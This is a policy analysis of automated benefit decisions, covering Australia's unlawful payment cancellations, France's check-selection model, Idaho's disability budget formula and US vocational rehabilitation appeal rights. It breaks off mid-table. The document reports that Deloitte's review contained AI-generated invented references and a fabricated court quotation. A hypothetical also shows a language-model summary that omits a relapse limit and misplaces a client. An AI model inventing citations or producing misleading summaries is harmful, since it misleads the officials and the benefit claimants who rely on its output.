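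Quality checks did not catch the error because they tested whether staff followed the procedure and whether the software matched DEWR's business rules, and both were out of date. External lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, about 17 months after the change, while advising on something else. DEWR received draft legal advice in March 2024 and stopped these cancellations on 4 July 2024. The Ombudsman accepted that the right response in September 2023 was unclear, but said that DEWR should have acted well before July once it had the draft advice.

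The Ombudsman and DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* both report that 964 people had their payments cancelled, with 985 cancellations in total. First Nations people made up 46% of this group, compared with an average of 16% of people using Workforce Australia's provider services. At least 24% of the group had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, cognitive impairment or an illness that needed frequent treatment. The true share could be higher because providers kept poor records.

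We cannot know how many of the 964 people would have kept their payments if a caseworker had considered the second question, but DEWR's own review suggests that it would often have mattered. In the first stage of the review, DEWR repaid people if the original decision was made without considering all the relevant information in the records. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people, about two thirds of the 964.

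### One wrong date, followed to the end

The error in cancelling payments for failure to reconnect within four weeks lasted much longer, almost four years. By law, the four weeks start on the day the person is notified of the reconnection requirement. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* describes two repairs to the software, which now uses the correct dates to calculate this period and sends the notices as intended. The error began in December 2020, when DEWR introduced the five days for resolving a missed obligation. DEWR discovered it in September 2024 while changing the system.

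DEWR does not explain which dates the software used. In this invented example, the software counts from the missed appointment and also fails to send Ruth's notice:

| Day | What happens | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ruth is having a relapse and misses an appointment. | Her provider, by calling her and recording the relapse as a valid reason |
| 7 | Five business days have passed. The software suspends her payment but sends no reconnection notice. | Her provider, by asking why she is still out of contact, or DEWR, by comparing suspensions with notices sent |
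| 28 | The software treats the four weeks as over and cancels her payment. | A caseworker, by looking for the notice before the cancellation took effect |
| 30 | Ruth is well enough to phone and learns that her payment has ended. | Services Australia, by reviewing the dates if Ruth asks it to |

Because no notice had gone out, Ruth's four weeks had not begun. Even if one had gone out on day 7, she would have had until day 35, so her call would have been in time.

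Human intervention mattered most on day 28, because until then Ruth could still have recovered all her money by reconnecting. A caseworker would have needed only a few minutes to find the notice and count four weeks from its date. She would have had to check the notice itself, because the deadline shown by the software was wrong. In December 2020, DEWR could have prevented the error for everyone by testing the software on a few made-up cases whose correct deadlines it had worked out from the law.

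Probably no one routinely made this check. The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes 45 cancellations under this rule as automated. They came after DEWR had stopped cancelling payments for persistent failures. DEWR did not stop reconnection cancellations until 24 September 2024.

Many more people may have lost money through this error than through the one affecting the 964. According to a joint statement by five organisations, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), the rules now back in force led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. One of the five, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. If this estimate covers the whole period of the fault, it averages roughly 82,000 people a year, so Economic Justice Australia may be treating nearly every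 reconnection cancellation as illegal.

That could be correct in law, but it would not mean that all 310,000 people lost money they should have had. Some had probably stopped contacting their provider because they had found work. Others will have gone without rent money because a letter never arrived. DEWR can tell the two groups apart only by examining individual records, as it did for the 964.

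The software had other defects. In April 2020 DEWR's IT staff found that it had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. In March 2025 ACOSS, the national council of welfare organisations, reported that DEWR had paused further penalties after failures affecting more than 10,000 people.

### The Deloitte review and its invented references

DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine whether the system worked as it should, and the review ran from December 2024 to June 2025. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's summary, Deloitte found that the system had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the law. Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

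The report itself later turned out to contain AI-generated errors, including references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of its fee. DEWR's website described the update of 26 September 2025 as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", which understated the seriousness of the invented quotation. The current page, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), shows that another corrected version replaced that one on 3 February 2026.

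Deloitte's main conclusion still holds because other evidence supports it. DEWR had found the fault in the reconnection dates before the review began, and the Ombudsman separately concluded that the cancellations for persistent failures were unlawful. DEWR has also kept the report's recommendations and begun the actions it marked as urgent.

The details of Deloitte's review deserve more caution because it contained invented references. According to DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, Deloitte evaluated the software, read policies and business rules, interviewed staff, compared similar programmes and reviewed academic literature. The invented references damage the legal and academic parts most. These do not show that the technical evaluation was wrong, but they give readers good reason to want someone else to check its evidence. It is also embarrassing that no reviewer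 caught the AI errors before a report on poorly supervised automation reached the government.

### Repayment and the burden of proof

By 1 December 2025, 604 of the 964 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445, or close to four weeks of the basic payment. This money replaces the lost benefit but allows little or nothing for late rent, debts or a lost home. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that DEWR consider the whole effect of its error, including non-financial losses.

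DEWR asked the people it had not recommended for immediate compensation to send more information, for example about illness, transport or family violence. Of these 313 people, 54 had done so by December. The others may have had nothing to add, or they may have moved house, misunderstood the letter or lost any record of why they missed an appointment three years earlier. The Ombudsman found it unfair to make people go to such lengths to retrieve old evidence when the agency had caused the error.

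In October 2026, DEWR began inviting people from the much larger group affected by the reconnection error to claim compensation. It is using its own data to find those most likely to be eligible, and anyone else can apply. The invitations help, but they do not guarantee payment, and people who are ill or homeless are still the least likely to respond. DEWR would reach more of them if it first repaid everyone whose records clearly show a missing notice or a wrong deadline.

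### What has resumed

DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the first report and those addressed to it in the second. Duggan, the head of DEWR, reports in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026) that the department and Services Australia have agreed who does what when a law changes. They have also been testing and mapping the processes that can affect a payment, and staff receive yearly training on how to use discretion.

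The framework is now partly back in force:

| Measure | State at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspension for missing an ordinary obligation | Never paused |
| Suspension for refusing suitable work | Resumed on 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | Resumed on 26 October 2026 after a pause of two years |
| Loss of one or two weeks' payment for persistent failures | Paused since March 2025 |
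| Cancellation for persistent failures | Paused since July 2024 |

Duggan expects the penalties that are still paused to resume in the first quarter of 2027. The government has promised that people will take part in key decisions and use discretion where the law requires it, but Duggan describes this as a condition for restarting those penalties. For reconnection cancellations, he mentions corrected software, better guidance and additional safeguards.

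The Antipoverty Centre (2026) claims in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the resumed cancellations can happen without human oversight. The centre campaigns against all compulsory activities, so its account is not neutral, but DEWR's published explanation does not contradict it. Correct dates and clear notices will prevent the old error, but they will not help someone who receives the notice in a psychiatric ward.

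Such a person would also need to get through by phone. The five organisations, one of which represents people with intellectual disability, report that callers to the national helpline routinely wait more than three hours for help with unfair penalties. They add that thousands of people with intellectual disability are subject to the framework. A written notice with a four-week deadline is a weak safeguard for them unless somebody explains it.

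A further protection, the Digital Protections Framework, is still missing. The 2022 law required the head of DEWR to establish it, with rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility. DEWR drafted a framework but postponed it to wait for government-wide rules after a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that had harmed benefit recipients. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years after Parliament required the framework, and restarted cancellations the following month without a final version.

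### A French model that selects people for checks

France's employment service, France Travail, has tested a statistical model that selects which job seekers to check. Details of the model became public in July 2026. It uses 26 variables, and France Travail trained it on about 60,000 past checks. Australia's software applied penalties under fixed rules, whereas the French model estimates who is worth investigating.

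France Travail defends the model and points to a correction for bias. There is a reasonable case for such a tool, because an agency can't check everyone and better selection would mean fewer pointless checks on people who follow the rules. If a member of staff carries out each check and decides what follows, the model alone can't stop anyone's payments.

Critics have good grounds to distrust the data. Past checks show only what staff found among the people they chose to examine, and what counted as a failure depended on their judgement. If staff often marked people with depression as not looking hard enough for work, a model could learn to select people with similar records, such as long gaps between applications, even without any health variables. Later checks could then seem to confirm that the model was right, as in the earlier example of the two offices.

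A correction for bias may reduce this problem, but only for the groups it covers. France Travail would have to know who is disabled to test whether the model selects too many disabled people who have met their obligations, but health data is sensitive and often incomplete. The Vienna test of Austria's system also showed that a correction can narrow the gap between two groups while increasing the total number of harmful errors.

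Even a useful model will select many people who have done nothing wrong. In a hypothetical case where 5% of job seekers would fail a check, 1,000 random checks would find about 50 failures. A model that tripled this rate would find about 150, but the other 850 people would still have to prove that they had looked for work. This may be a small nuisance for someone with a tidy list of applications, but it could be much harder for a person with a brain injury who can't remember which employers he contacted.

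### Whether to ban such profiling

Amnesty International calls for a ban on this kind of profiling. The best reason for a ban is that people come under suspicion because they resemble others who failed a check, regardless of their own conduct. They would find it hard to object, because their data may be accurate and the selection is not a formal decision. Profiling for extra help can also go wrong, but an unnecessary offer of a job coach does far less harm than an unnecessary investigation.

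Australia's experience also weakens the argument that agencies can correct mistakes as they arise. Officials could have found the system's two main errors by comparing the software with a few lines of law, yet one went unnoticed for about 17 months and the other for almost four years. Bias in a statistical model would be harder to find, because each check might look justified on its own.

However, a ban on profiling would not end the checks. Staff would choose whom to check by some other method, such as a manager's rule or their own suspicions, which could be just as unfair and leave fewer records to examine. The ban also would not have helped the 964 Australians, because the software that cancelled their payments did not profile them.

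Random selection is a good answer to the first of these objections. It costs little, needs no personal data and doesn't single out people with unusual health or work histories. France Travail should therefore have to show that its model does much better than random selection, and that it doesn't lead to more checks on disabled people who have met their obligations. It could test this by selecting some people at random and others with the model, then having staff check everyone without knowing how each person was selected. The case for a ban is stronger until an agency publishes such results.

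If the results were good, review and correction could be enough, but only if the person under investigation is protected. Staff should not see the score when they decide on a sanction, because a high score could make an ordinary gap in someone's job search look like evasion. The payment should also continue until any appeal is over, so that a person sanctioned by mistake doesn't go without the money while she tries to prove it. US rules are similar in that they generally keep vocational rehabilitation services running during an appeal.

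## Idaho's budget formula for disability services

Idaho's software calculated once a year how much each adult with a developmental disability could spend on services, whereas Australia's stopped payments that people already received. The Idaho software also filled in the letter announcing the figure. Many budgets fell in late 2011, and in January 2012 twelve participants sued the state's Department of Health and Welfare. Their case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, concerns disability services rather than vocational rehabilitation, but the court opinions describe a computed service budget in unusual detail.

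The programme is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It serves people who qualify for a place in an institution but choose to live at home or in the community, and it had 3,288 participants in July 2013. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Ninth Circuit, 2015), the services include help at home, transport, equipment, meals, nursing and supported employment, which helps a disabled person get and keep an ordinary job.

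One budget pays for all of these services. Daniel, an invented participant with an intellectual disability, clears tables in a canteen three mornings a week. His budget pays for a job coach and for someone who helps him get ready for work. If the budget falls, he may have to give up one of these supports and could then lose his job.

### From an answer to a dollar amount

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains the calculation. An assessor working for a contractor visits the participant and someone who knows him well, usually a guardian or relative. She fills in a six-page inventory of needs by hand, ticking boxes for things such as mobility, medication and living situation. She also fills in a commercial test booklet, the Scales of Independent Behavior – Revised (SIB-R), rating how well he does tasks such as copying a circle and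 how often he hurts himself or breaks things. She adds up the ratings, copies them onto worksheets and enters the results in the software.

The software gives each answer a dollar value:

budget = c + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

Here c is a constant, and each a is the amount, positive or negative, for one answer. For a participant known as K.C., the 2011–12 calculation started from a constant of $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before her other answers were counted. The assessor chose the answers but had no control over their dollar values. K.C. then had to draw up a service plan that cost no more than the total, and a care manager at the department approved or refused it.

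The department had changed the formula in July 2011, saying it wanted to take account of living situation. It altered the amounts, stopped counting whether a person needed help with mobility, and cut the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. Courthouse News described this as a cut of nearly 55% in the benchmark budget. Participants' budgets did not necessarily fall by that much, because other answers could now add more, as K.C.'s living situation did. But someone who needed as much help as before could get a smaller budget because the formula no longer counted mobility.

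At first the department would not disclose the formula. It called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the participants. A 2012 injunction restored the plaintiffs' earlier budgets and barred new cuts until the department had sent proper notices and let people copy the documents behind the calculation. In a partial settlement in 2016, the department agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its methods.

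### Faults in the data and the upkeep

The department built the formula from records for 2009 and 2010, which included people's assessments and what Medicaid had paid for them. Most of the records turned out to be unusable:

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Original records | 3,512 |
| After the department discarded plainly wrong ones | About 2,212 |
| After it removed those whose Medicaid number matched nobody in its systems | About 1,569 |
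| After it removed incomplete or unbelievable ones, such as a budget of $24 million | 998 |
| Records the statistical software could use | 733 |

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho put the unused share of records at 66%, but only 733 of the 3,512 records were used, which leaves 79% unused. The court's figure seems to leave out the first 1,300 discarded records.

The department argued that 733 records were enough, which might have been true if the lost records had resembled the ones it kept. But its own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, probably because of a change in record-keeping there. If services in that region cost more than elsewhere, the formula would set budgets there too low, however many records it used from other places. Judge B. Lynn Winmill also thought that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to poor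 quality control. Even correct payment records would show only what help people had received, not what they needed. The data behind return-to-work models have the same limit.

The department knew it should recalculate the formula every year but didn't, and it never checked how many people received too little. One official estimated that up to 15% of budgets might need to be higher, and another estimated that up to 10% were inadequate. With about 3,600 participants, those upper limits would mean roughly 540 and 360 people. A programme manager, Jean Christensen, said the department had intended to test the formula regularly but had stopped on legal advice while the case was going on.

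In its defence, the department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill answered that an average is a poor guide to people far from it. A more basic problem is that nobody could spend more than the budget, so average spending would be below the average budget even if hundreds of people had run out of money.

### Appealing without a reason

The department had once offered a reconsideration stage, in which staff reviewed the software's figure. Of the budgets they reviewed, 62% rose, which suggests that human review was correcting many mistakes before the department abolished it. The 62% is not the formula's error rate, because people with low budgets presumably had the most reason to ask for reconsideration.

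After that, participants had to appeal. In its 2011 notices, the department mentioned the needs inventory and a review of the case file and gave a dollar figure, but did not explain why the figure had fallen. Participants had 28 days to contest it. First a programme manager, Christensen, reviewed the file, and she could raise the budget only if "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase, so she used her own judgement. Participants she refused were not told why.

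The Ninth Circuit quotes an Idaho law that also allows a higher budget when a person needs it to get or keep a job. A separate route, exception review, was open to people who qualified for employment support or the most intensive help with living, but about a third of participants could not use it.

The hearing officer could uphold the department's decision or send it back, but could not change the budget or approve a service. An officer who was convinced that the formula had set Daniel's budget too low could only ask the department to reconsider, and if Daniel's answers stayed the same, the software would produce the same figure.

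Daniel would also have trouble showing that an answer was wrong. Participants could look at parts of the SIB-R booklet but could not copy them or use the booklet at the hearing. The publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would prepare for the test. Yet an assessor could easily make a mistake when copying scores from one page to another, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

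Many participants could not have managed an appeal alone. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho that most of her clients could not read the notice. In March 2015, 859 participants had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. For many of them, help with an appeal depended on a volunteer. A lawyer asked Christensen how the department made sure such people could appeal if nobody volunteered, and she replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

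### What the courts held in 2015 and 2016

In June 2015, the Ninth Circuit ruled that a lower budget itself took away a participant's right to the same level of service the next year, because no plan could cost more than the budget without a successful appeal. The court rejected the department's argument that a budget notice took nothing away. The department had argued that participants still had the current year's services, would lose some only if a care manager refused a plan, and might win the money back on appeal.

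The judges held that participants had a constitutionally protected property interest in their services, so due process required the state to treat them fairly before taking those services away. The department had to give its reason "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense", but its 2011 notices included no reason for the cuts. Medicaid rules also require reasons. The appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, so the judges decided only that the participants were likely to win.

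In 2012 the department drafted a notice with the full calculation and the needs inventory attached, but the trial court rejected it because it did not explain why the budget had changed. A list of this year's amounts doesn't show Daniel what changed unless he finds last year's list and compares the two line by line.

In March 2016 Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their property, violating due process. He judged the appeal process by a test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs what a person could lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. The ban on the SIB-R booklet failed this test because participants could lose vital services, scoring errors were likely, and a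 court order limiting who saw the booklet would meet most of the publisher's concerns.

He gave the department 90 days to produce four plans:

- to let participants see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in an appeal;
- to make sure that a suitable person had agreed to help each participant before the department reviewed an appeal or confirmed a cut;
- to define "health and safety" and list the documents that would prove a need;
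- to improve the formula and test it regularly.

Winmill also rejected the department's third draft of a notice because it had a single tick box for changes the assessor had "observed or verified". An assessor could tick it after only hearing that a man could now dress himself, without explaining who had told her. He suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with a space to explain how the assessor had verified the change.

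The judge dismissed the claim that the budget limits discriminated on their face. He said that only evidence about each person could show whether a cut risked putting that person in an institution. He did not demand a perfect formula or unlimited budgets.

### A settlement without a new formula

The department settled later that year without admitting liability. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016), it had to replace the formula, with a goal of 24 months, and test the new one regularly. Until then, participants have these protections:

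- They keep their highest budget since 1 July 2011, unless the old formula gives them more.
- They can get copies of their completed SIB-R booklets.
- If the department refuses an increase, it must explain its reasons individually and in writing.
- A participant who wants a representative gets one before the appeal goes ahead. If no unpaid helper is available, the department pays a trained service coordinator or support broker for up to eight hours, and for more if the case reasonably needs it.
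- The department does not send a lawyer to a hearing if the participant's side has none.

These terms protect existing participants well. New applicants have no earlier budget, so the formula that Winmill found unconstitutional still sets their first one, though they can appeal.

The replacement is still not in place. A working group that included the participants' lawyers compared three assessment tools, and the department chose the Supports Intensity Scale – Adult Version (SIS-A). The department missed the court's June 2022 deadline, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025). Idaho had accepted extra federal money, and the department said the conditions attached to it would force the department to run the old and new assessments side by side. It postponed the launch without asking the court for more time.

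The SIS-A's publisher also refused to let participants see the user's manual. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) rejected the department's argument that its proposed notice would contain everything due process required. Judge Candy Dale wrote that keeping the manual from participants throughout the process, even during appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process" (quoted by the ACLU of Idaho). The ruling stood when the department challenged it in 2024, and the publisher then stopped working with Idaho. Apparently nobody in the working group had thought to ask about the manual. Before signing a contract for an assessment tool, an agency should settle whether participants can see its manual.

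On 31 March 2025 Winmill held the department in contempt and ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He called it a close question because the department had made serious efforts. A special master, an expert the court appointed to help carry out the settlement, was already working with both sides to find another tool. In September 2025 the department's consultants held public sessions on how to choose the new tool, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

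By January 2026 the department was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The same document sets out an option that would leave the rate for residential support providers 10% lower than in September 2025. If such cuts cause providers to leave, participants with protected budgets could still be unable to find a provider. Participants may also be confused about which assessment comes next, because the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's undated page *About the KW Lawsuit* still names the SIS-A.

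### Arkansas: correct answers, wrong hours

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set weekly hours of care in a Medicaid home-care programme. Nurses, who had previously used their own judgement, now entered the answers to a long assessment, and the software assigned each person a level with a set number of hours. Colin Lecher's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (The Verge, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

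Legal Aid of Arkansas went to court, and the case revealed two mistakes. The vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that left out problems related to diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave incorrect results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. In 2018 a state judge barred the method because Arkansas had adopted it without proper public notice.

These mistakes were in the software, so they could have occurred even if a nurse had answered every question correctly and the patient had agreed with every answer. A line showing how the software had counted cerebral palsy might have revealed the problem, which would not have been visible in a copy of the assessment.

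### A notice that a person can answer

Suppose Daniel receives this invented notice:

> We have completed your annual assessment and reviewed your file. Your individual budget for the coming year is $29,400. You may appeal within 28 days.

He can't even see that his budget has fallen, let alone why. To contest it, he needs the old and new amounts, each change that made a difference, and the evidence for each new answer. He also needs to know what would justify a higher budget, how to get the records and who can help him. The Idaho rulings require reasons, an explanation of what the assessor relied on, and written standards. They do not require a dollar amount for each reason, but without one Daniel can't tell which reasons are worth disputing. A better notice, dated 31 March, might read:

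> **Your budget is going down by $6,600**
>
> Your budget is $36,000 now. From 1 July it will be $29,400. There are three reasons.
>
> **1. Getting dressed ($2,900 less)**
>
> Last year we wrote that you need help to get dressed. This year we wrote that you do not. The assessor did not see you get dressed. She asked Mark Hill, who works at your day centre, on 3 March.
>
> **2. Hurting yourself ($1,500 less)**
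>
> Last year your sister told us that this happened every week. This year she told us that it happens about once a month.
>
> **3. A new formula ($2,200 less)**
>
> We used to add money for people who need help to move around. We no longer do this for anyone. Your own needs have not changed.
>
> **You can ask for more money** if you need it to stay healthy or safe, or to get or keep a job. Page 2 explains the rules and lists papers you can send us.
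>
> **If you think we are wrong, you can appeal until 28 April.** Your services will stay the same until we decide. You can call us if you want someone to help you for free. You can also have free copies of both assessments, the scoring and the full calculation.

Mark Hill only sees Daniel after he has arrived, so Daniel can now answer the first reason with a letter from the woman who dresses him every morning. The second reason may be accurate, but his sister could explain that he hurts himself less often because of the support the department now wants to cut.

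A better notice would not be enough if the hearing officer could only send the case back, as in Idaho, rather than order a change, as hearing officers can in US vocational rehabilitation. The third reason is harder to contest anywhere because it does not depend on any fact about Daniel. He could ask for an exception to keep his job, but he would probably need a lawsuit like *K.W. v. Armstrong* to get the formula changed. The participants' lawyers in that case had earned more than $400,000 in fees by March 2016.

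## Review and appeal rights in US vocational rehabilitation

Hearing officers in US vocational rehabilitation have more power than Idaho's, and federal law also limits how an agency may reach its decision. Although the main rules were written in 2014 and 2016, long before counsellors had chatbots, they would still prevent an agency from sorting its clients as Austria or Sweden did.

### Decisions that agency staff must make

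The state agency is responsible for every decision about eligibility and services. *State agency for administration*, a section of the online federal regulations (eCFR), forbids it to delegate this responsibility to "any other agency or individual". Under the eCFR's assessment rules, qualified personnel must find that the applicant has a physical or mental impairment and that it seriously hinders her employment. A qualified counsellor employed by the agency must then find that she needs vocational rehabilitation to prepare for, get, keep, advance in or regain suitable work.

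These rules would prohibit a vendor's program from refusing applicants by itself, but would allow a counsellor to read a score and then decide for herself. The regulations are less clear about a counsellor who signs whatever the software suggests. Austria's courts could examine that problem under Article 22 of the GDPR, but the US rules on vocational rehabilitation have no equivalent. A client would probably have to argue that a counsellor who never considered the file had not made a determination.

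The agency has 60 days to decide on eligibility, starting once the applicant has asked for services, supplied enough information to begin the assessment and made herself available for it. Any request for services counts, even if it isn't on the agency's form. A message to the agency's automated assistant might count as a request, and an agency that doesn't read those messages could miss its deadline without knowing it.

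The agency can't close an application before deciding whether the applicant is eligible unless the applicant has declined or been unavailable for the assessment and staff have also made "a reasonable number of attempts" to contact them. The regulations don't specify how many attempts are required or mention automatic messages. Five automatic texts to a disconnected phone would look like five attempts in the case file, so a member of staff should try another way of reaching the applicant before closing the case.

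The client has more control over the plan, including the job goal, the services, who provides them, where, and how the agency buys them. The U.S. Code calls this informed choice and requires agencies to offer support to people who need help with it because of a cognitive disability. A counsellor may show the client a model's ranking of training providers as one piece of information, but showing only the top-ranked provider takes away part of her choice. The agency can extend the 90-day deadline for completing the plan only to a specific date that she has agreed to.

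### Why a poor forecast cannot prove ineligibility

Once staff have found that an applicant's impairment seriously hinders employment, the agency must presume that the applicant can benefit from its services. Before finding someone too severely disabled to benefit, it must let them try real work, with support such as a job coach or assistive technology. These trials must be varied and long enough for the agency to judge fairly, and must take place in ordinary workplaces as far as possible.

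The agency needs "clear and convincing evidence" to find that an applicant can't benefit from vocational rehabilitation. According to a note in the eCFR, this is the highest standard in US civil law. Under the note, the agency must have a high degree of certainty, and an intelligence test result alone would not be enough.

Suppose a model gives Paul, the driver with a brain injury, a 10% chance of being in work in a year. Even if that is right, ten of every 100 people like him would be working, so the forecast can't establish that he is incapable of work. It also doesn't measure how much services would help him. In the earlier example, a job coach would raise Paul's chance substantially, from 10% without any service to 35%.

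The U.S. Code also requires an individual decision that does not depend on assumptions about broad categories of disability. A forecast mostly reflects what happened to other people with similar records, while an intelligence test at least measures something about Paul himself. The forecast could be a reason to plan his work trials carefully, but it can't replace them.

Before refusing a person services, the agency must consult them fully and then give them its reasons in writing, including the clear and convincing evidence. It must review a finding that the person can't benefit within 12 months, and they can ask for further reviews after that. These reviews help protect people who are still recovering from an injury.

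A favourable forecast could also lead to a wrongful refusal. A counsellor might see that Anna, the office worker with back pain, has an 80% chance of finding work without help, and conclude that she doesn't need the programme. But the legal test is whether she needs services to get or keep work that suits her abilities, interests and choices. The forecast may cover any job, including one that would injure her back again.

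### A model's inputs and the legal criteria

Many of the facts that predict employment best are ones an agency may not use. For the order of selection, the test is even stricter than the list of forbidden factors suggests. eCFR's *Ability to serve all eligible individuals; order of selection for services* allows a state only to refine the three criteria for a "significant disability", and then rules out "any other factors":

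1. A severe impairment seriously limits at least one functional capacity, such as mobility or work tolerance.
2. The person will probably need multiple services over an extended period.
3. The limits result from a listed condition, such as multiple sclerosis, or from any other disability that limits the person to a comparable degree.

The usual inputs of a prediction model fare badly under these rules:

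| Input | To decide eligibility | To set a priority category |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race or national origin | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Diagnosis | Not allowed as the only reason for a refusal | Type of disability not allowed, but its effect on functioning counts |
| Education | Not allowed | Not one of the three criteria |
| Work history or current employment | Not allowed | Not one of the three criteria |
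| Job goal | Type of expected job not allowed | Type of expected job not allowed |
| Income or expected cost of services | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Source of referral | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Local unemployment rate | Not one of the eligibility requirements | Not one of the three criteria |
| Serious limits on functioning | Relevant to whether the impairment hinders employment | Allowed |
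| Need for several services over a long period | Particular service needs not allowed | Allowed, but not the need for one specific service |

Austria's system used age, gender, education and previous career, so a US agency could not use it for either decision. Even a model that used only the permitted facts about functioning could still rank people by how likely they are to work, but the law requires the agency to put those with the most significant disabilities first. Those people would often be near the bottom of the model's ranking.

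Software could still help a counsellor apply the legal criteria, for example by searching a long medical file for every passage about walking, memory or fatigue. The counsellor would then judge how serious each limit is.

Under an exception in the law, a state may choose to serve people outside the order if they need specific services or equipment to keep a job. If Ruth applies while the hospital still employs her, a counsellor in a state that does this might be able to help her immediately. But if an intake tool records only that she has a job, and not that she may lose it, the counsellor could miss that the exception may apply.

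### One wrong answer in Oregon

Each state decides how many limits on functioning make a disability "most significant". The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Order of Selection* puts people with a substantial barrier to employment in three or more areas in category 1, those with a barrier in one or two areas in category 2, and other eligible people in category 3. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *OAR 582-100-0015* gives seven examples of these areas: mobility, communication, self-care, self-direction, interpersonal skills, work tolerance and work skills. To be in category 2, a person must also be likely to need two or more services over an extended period.

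Suppose Ruth lives in Oregon and applies during a good month. Her neurologist writes that she currently walks without help but can manage only a few steps during a relapse. The counsellor asks a language model to summarise the letter, and the summary says only that Ruth walks without help. Ruth's answers then look like this:

| Area | Correct answer | Answer in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Work tolerance | Serious limit: she is exhausted after four hours | Serious limit |
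| Work skills | Serious limit: her hands go numb, so she can't use knives safely | Serious limit |
| Mobility | Serious limit: she can hardly walk during a relapse | No serious limit |
| The other four areas | No serious limit | No serious limit |
| Total | 3 | 2 |
| Category | 1 | 2 |

The summary contains no false statements, but it moves Ruth behind everyone in category 1, including people who apply months after her. Oregon serves people in category 2 only when nobody in category 1 is waiting. Its agency tells referring organisations that it can't predict how long anyone will wait.

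A hypothetical example illustrates how much this can matter. There are 300 people waiting in category 1, 120 of whom applied before Ruth. Each month, the agency takes 60 people off the list and 40 new people join category 1. With the correct answer, Ruth would wait about two months. In category 2, she would have to wait until the category 1 list was empty, which would take 15 months because it shrinks by only 20 people a month. If 60 new people joined category 1 each month, she would never reach the front.

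The same mistake would make no difference in Wisconsin. Wisconsin DVR's *Order of Selection* (updated June 2026) requires serious limits in at least four areas for category 1, so Ruth would be in category 2 even with the correct answers. If a vendor trained software on Oregon's categories and sold it in Wisconsin, the software would put everyone with serious limits in exactly three areas in the wrong category.

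Software that copies data from other agencies could also put people in the wrong category. According to a fact sheet from the federal Rehabilitation Services Administration (RSA), people who receive Social Security disability benefits automatically count as having a significant disability, but the state must assess them further to see whether they belong in the top category. A program that used only the benefit record would leave some people who belong in the top category in category 2.

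Placement in a low category can amount to a refusal of services. According to Maryland DORS's *The Waiting List*, the agency doesn't expect to serve eligible people in category 3 in the foreseeable future. Even the top category doesn't guarantee prompt help. According to IDVR's *Order of Selection Update* (2026), Idaho's agency had only partly opened that category by 30 March 2026, and newly eligible people still joined a waiting list.

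The best time to catch the error about Ruth is before she is assigned a category. Utah's rehabilitation office, USOR, says a counsellor works with each client to determine how the disability affects them in seven functional areas. Ruth might not object to reading in a summary that she walks without help, because today she does. If the counsellor asks what happens in a relapse, the mistake will probably become clear quickly.

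### Following the error through an appeal

The agency must tell Ruth what the categories are, which one she is in and that she has a right to appeal. But the federal rule doesn't require this notice to list her answers in the seven areas. The agency could tell her she is in "category 2" without telling her that it has recorded no serious limit on her mobility. Someone in a category that the agency never expects to serve may therefore learn much less than someone it finds ineligible, who has a right to written reasons.

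Ruth can start by asking the counsellor how she reached the result. She can also ask the agency to correct information in her record that is inaccurate or misleading. "Walks without help" is accurate today, but she can ask for it to be corrected because it is misleading about her illness. If the agency refuses to change the entry, it must record her request in the file. On its waiting-list page, Maryland also invites clients to tell their counsellor if their disability gets worse or they have new information about it.

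If this fails, she can request a formal review. The time limits come from eCFR's *Review of determinations made by designated State unit personnel*. In this table, day 0 is the day she makes her request:

| Step | How it works | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| Informal resolution | A state may offer it, but can't use it to deny her a hearing. | Day 60, unless both sides agree to more time |
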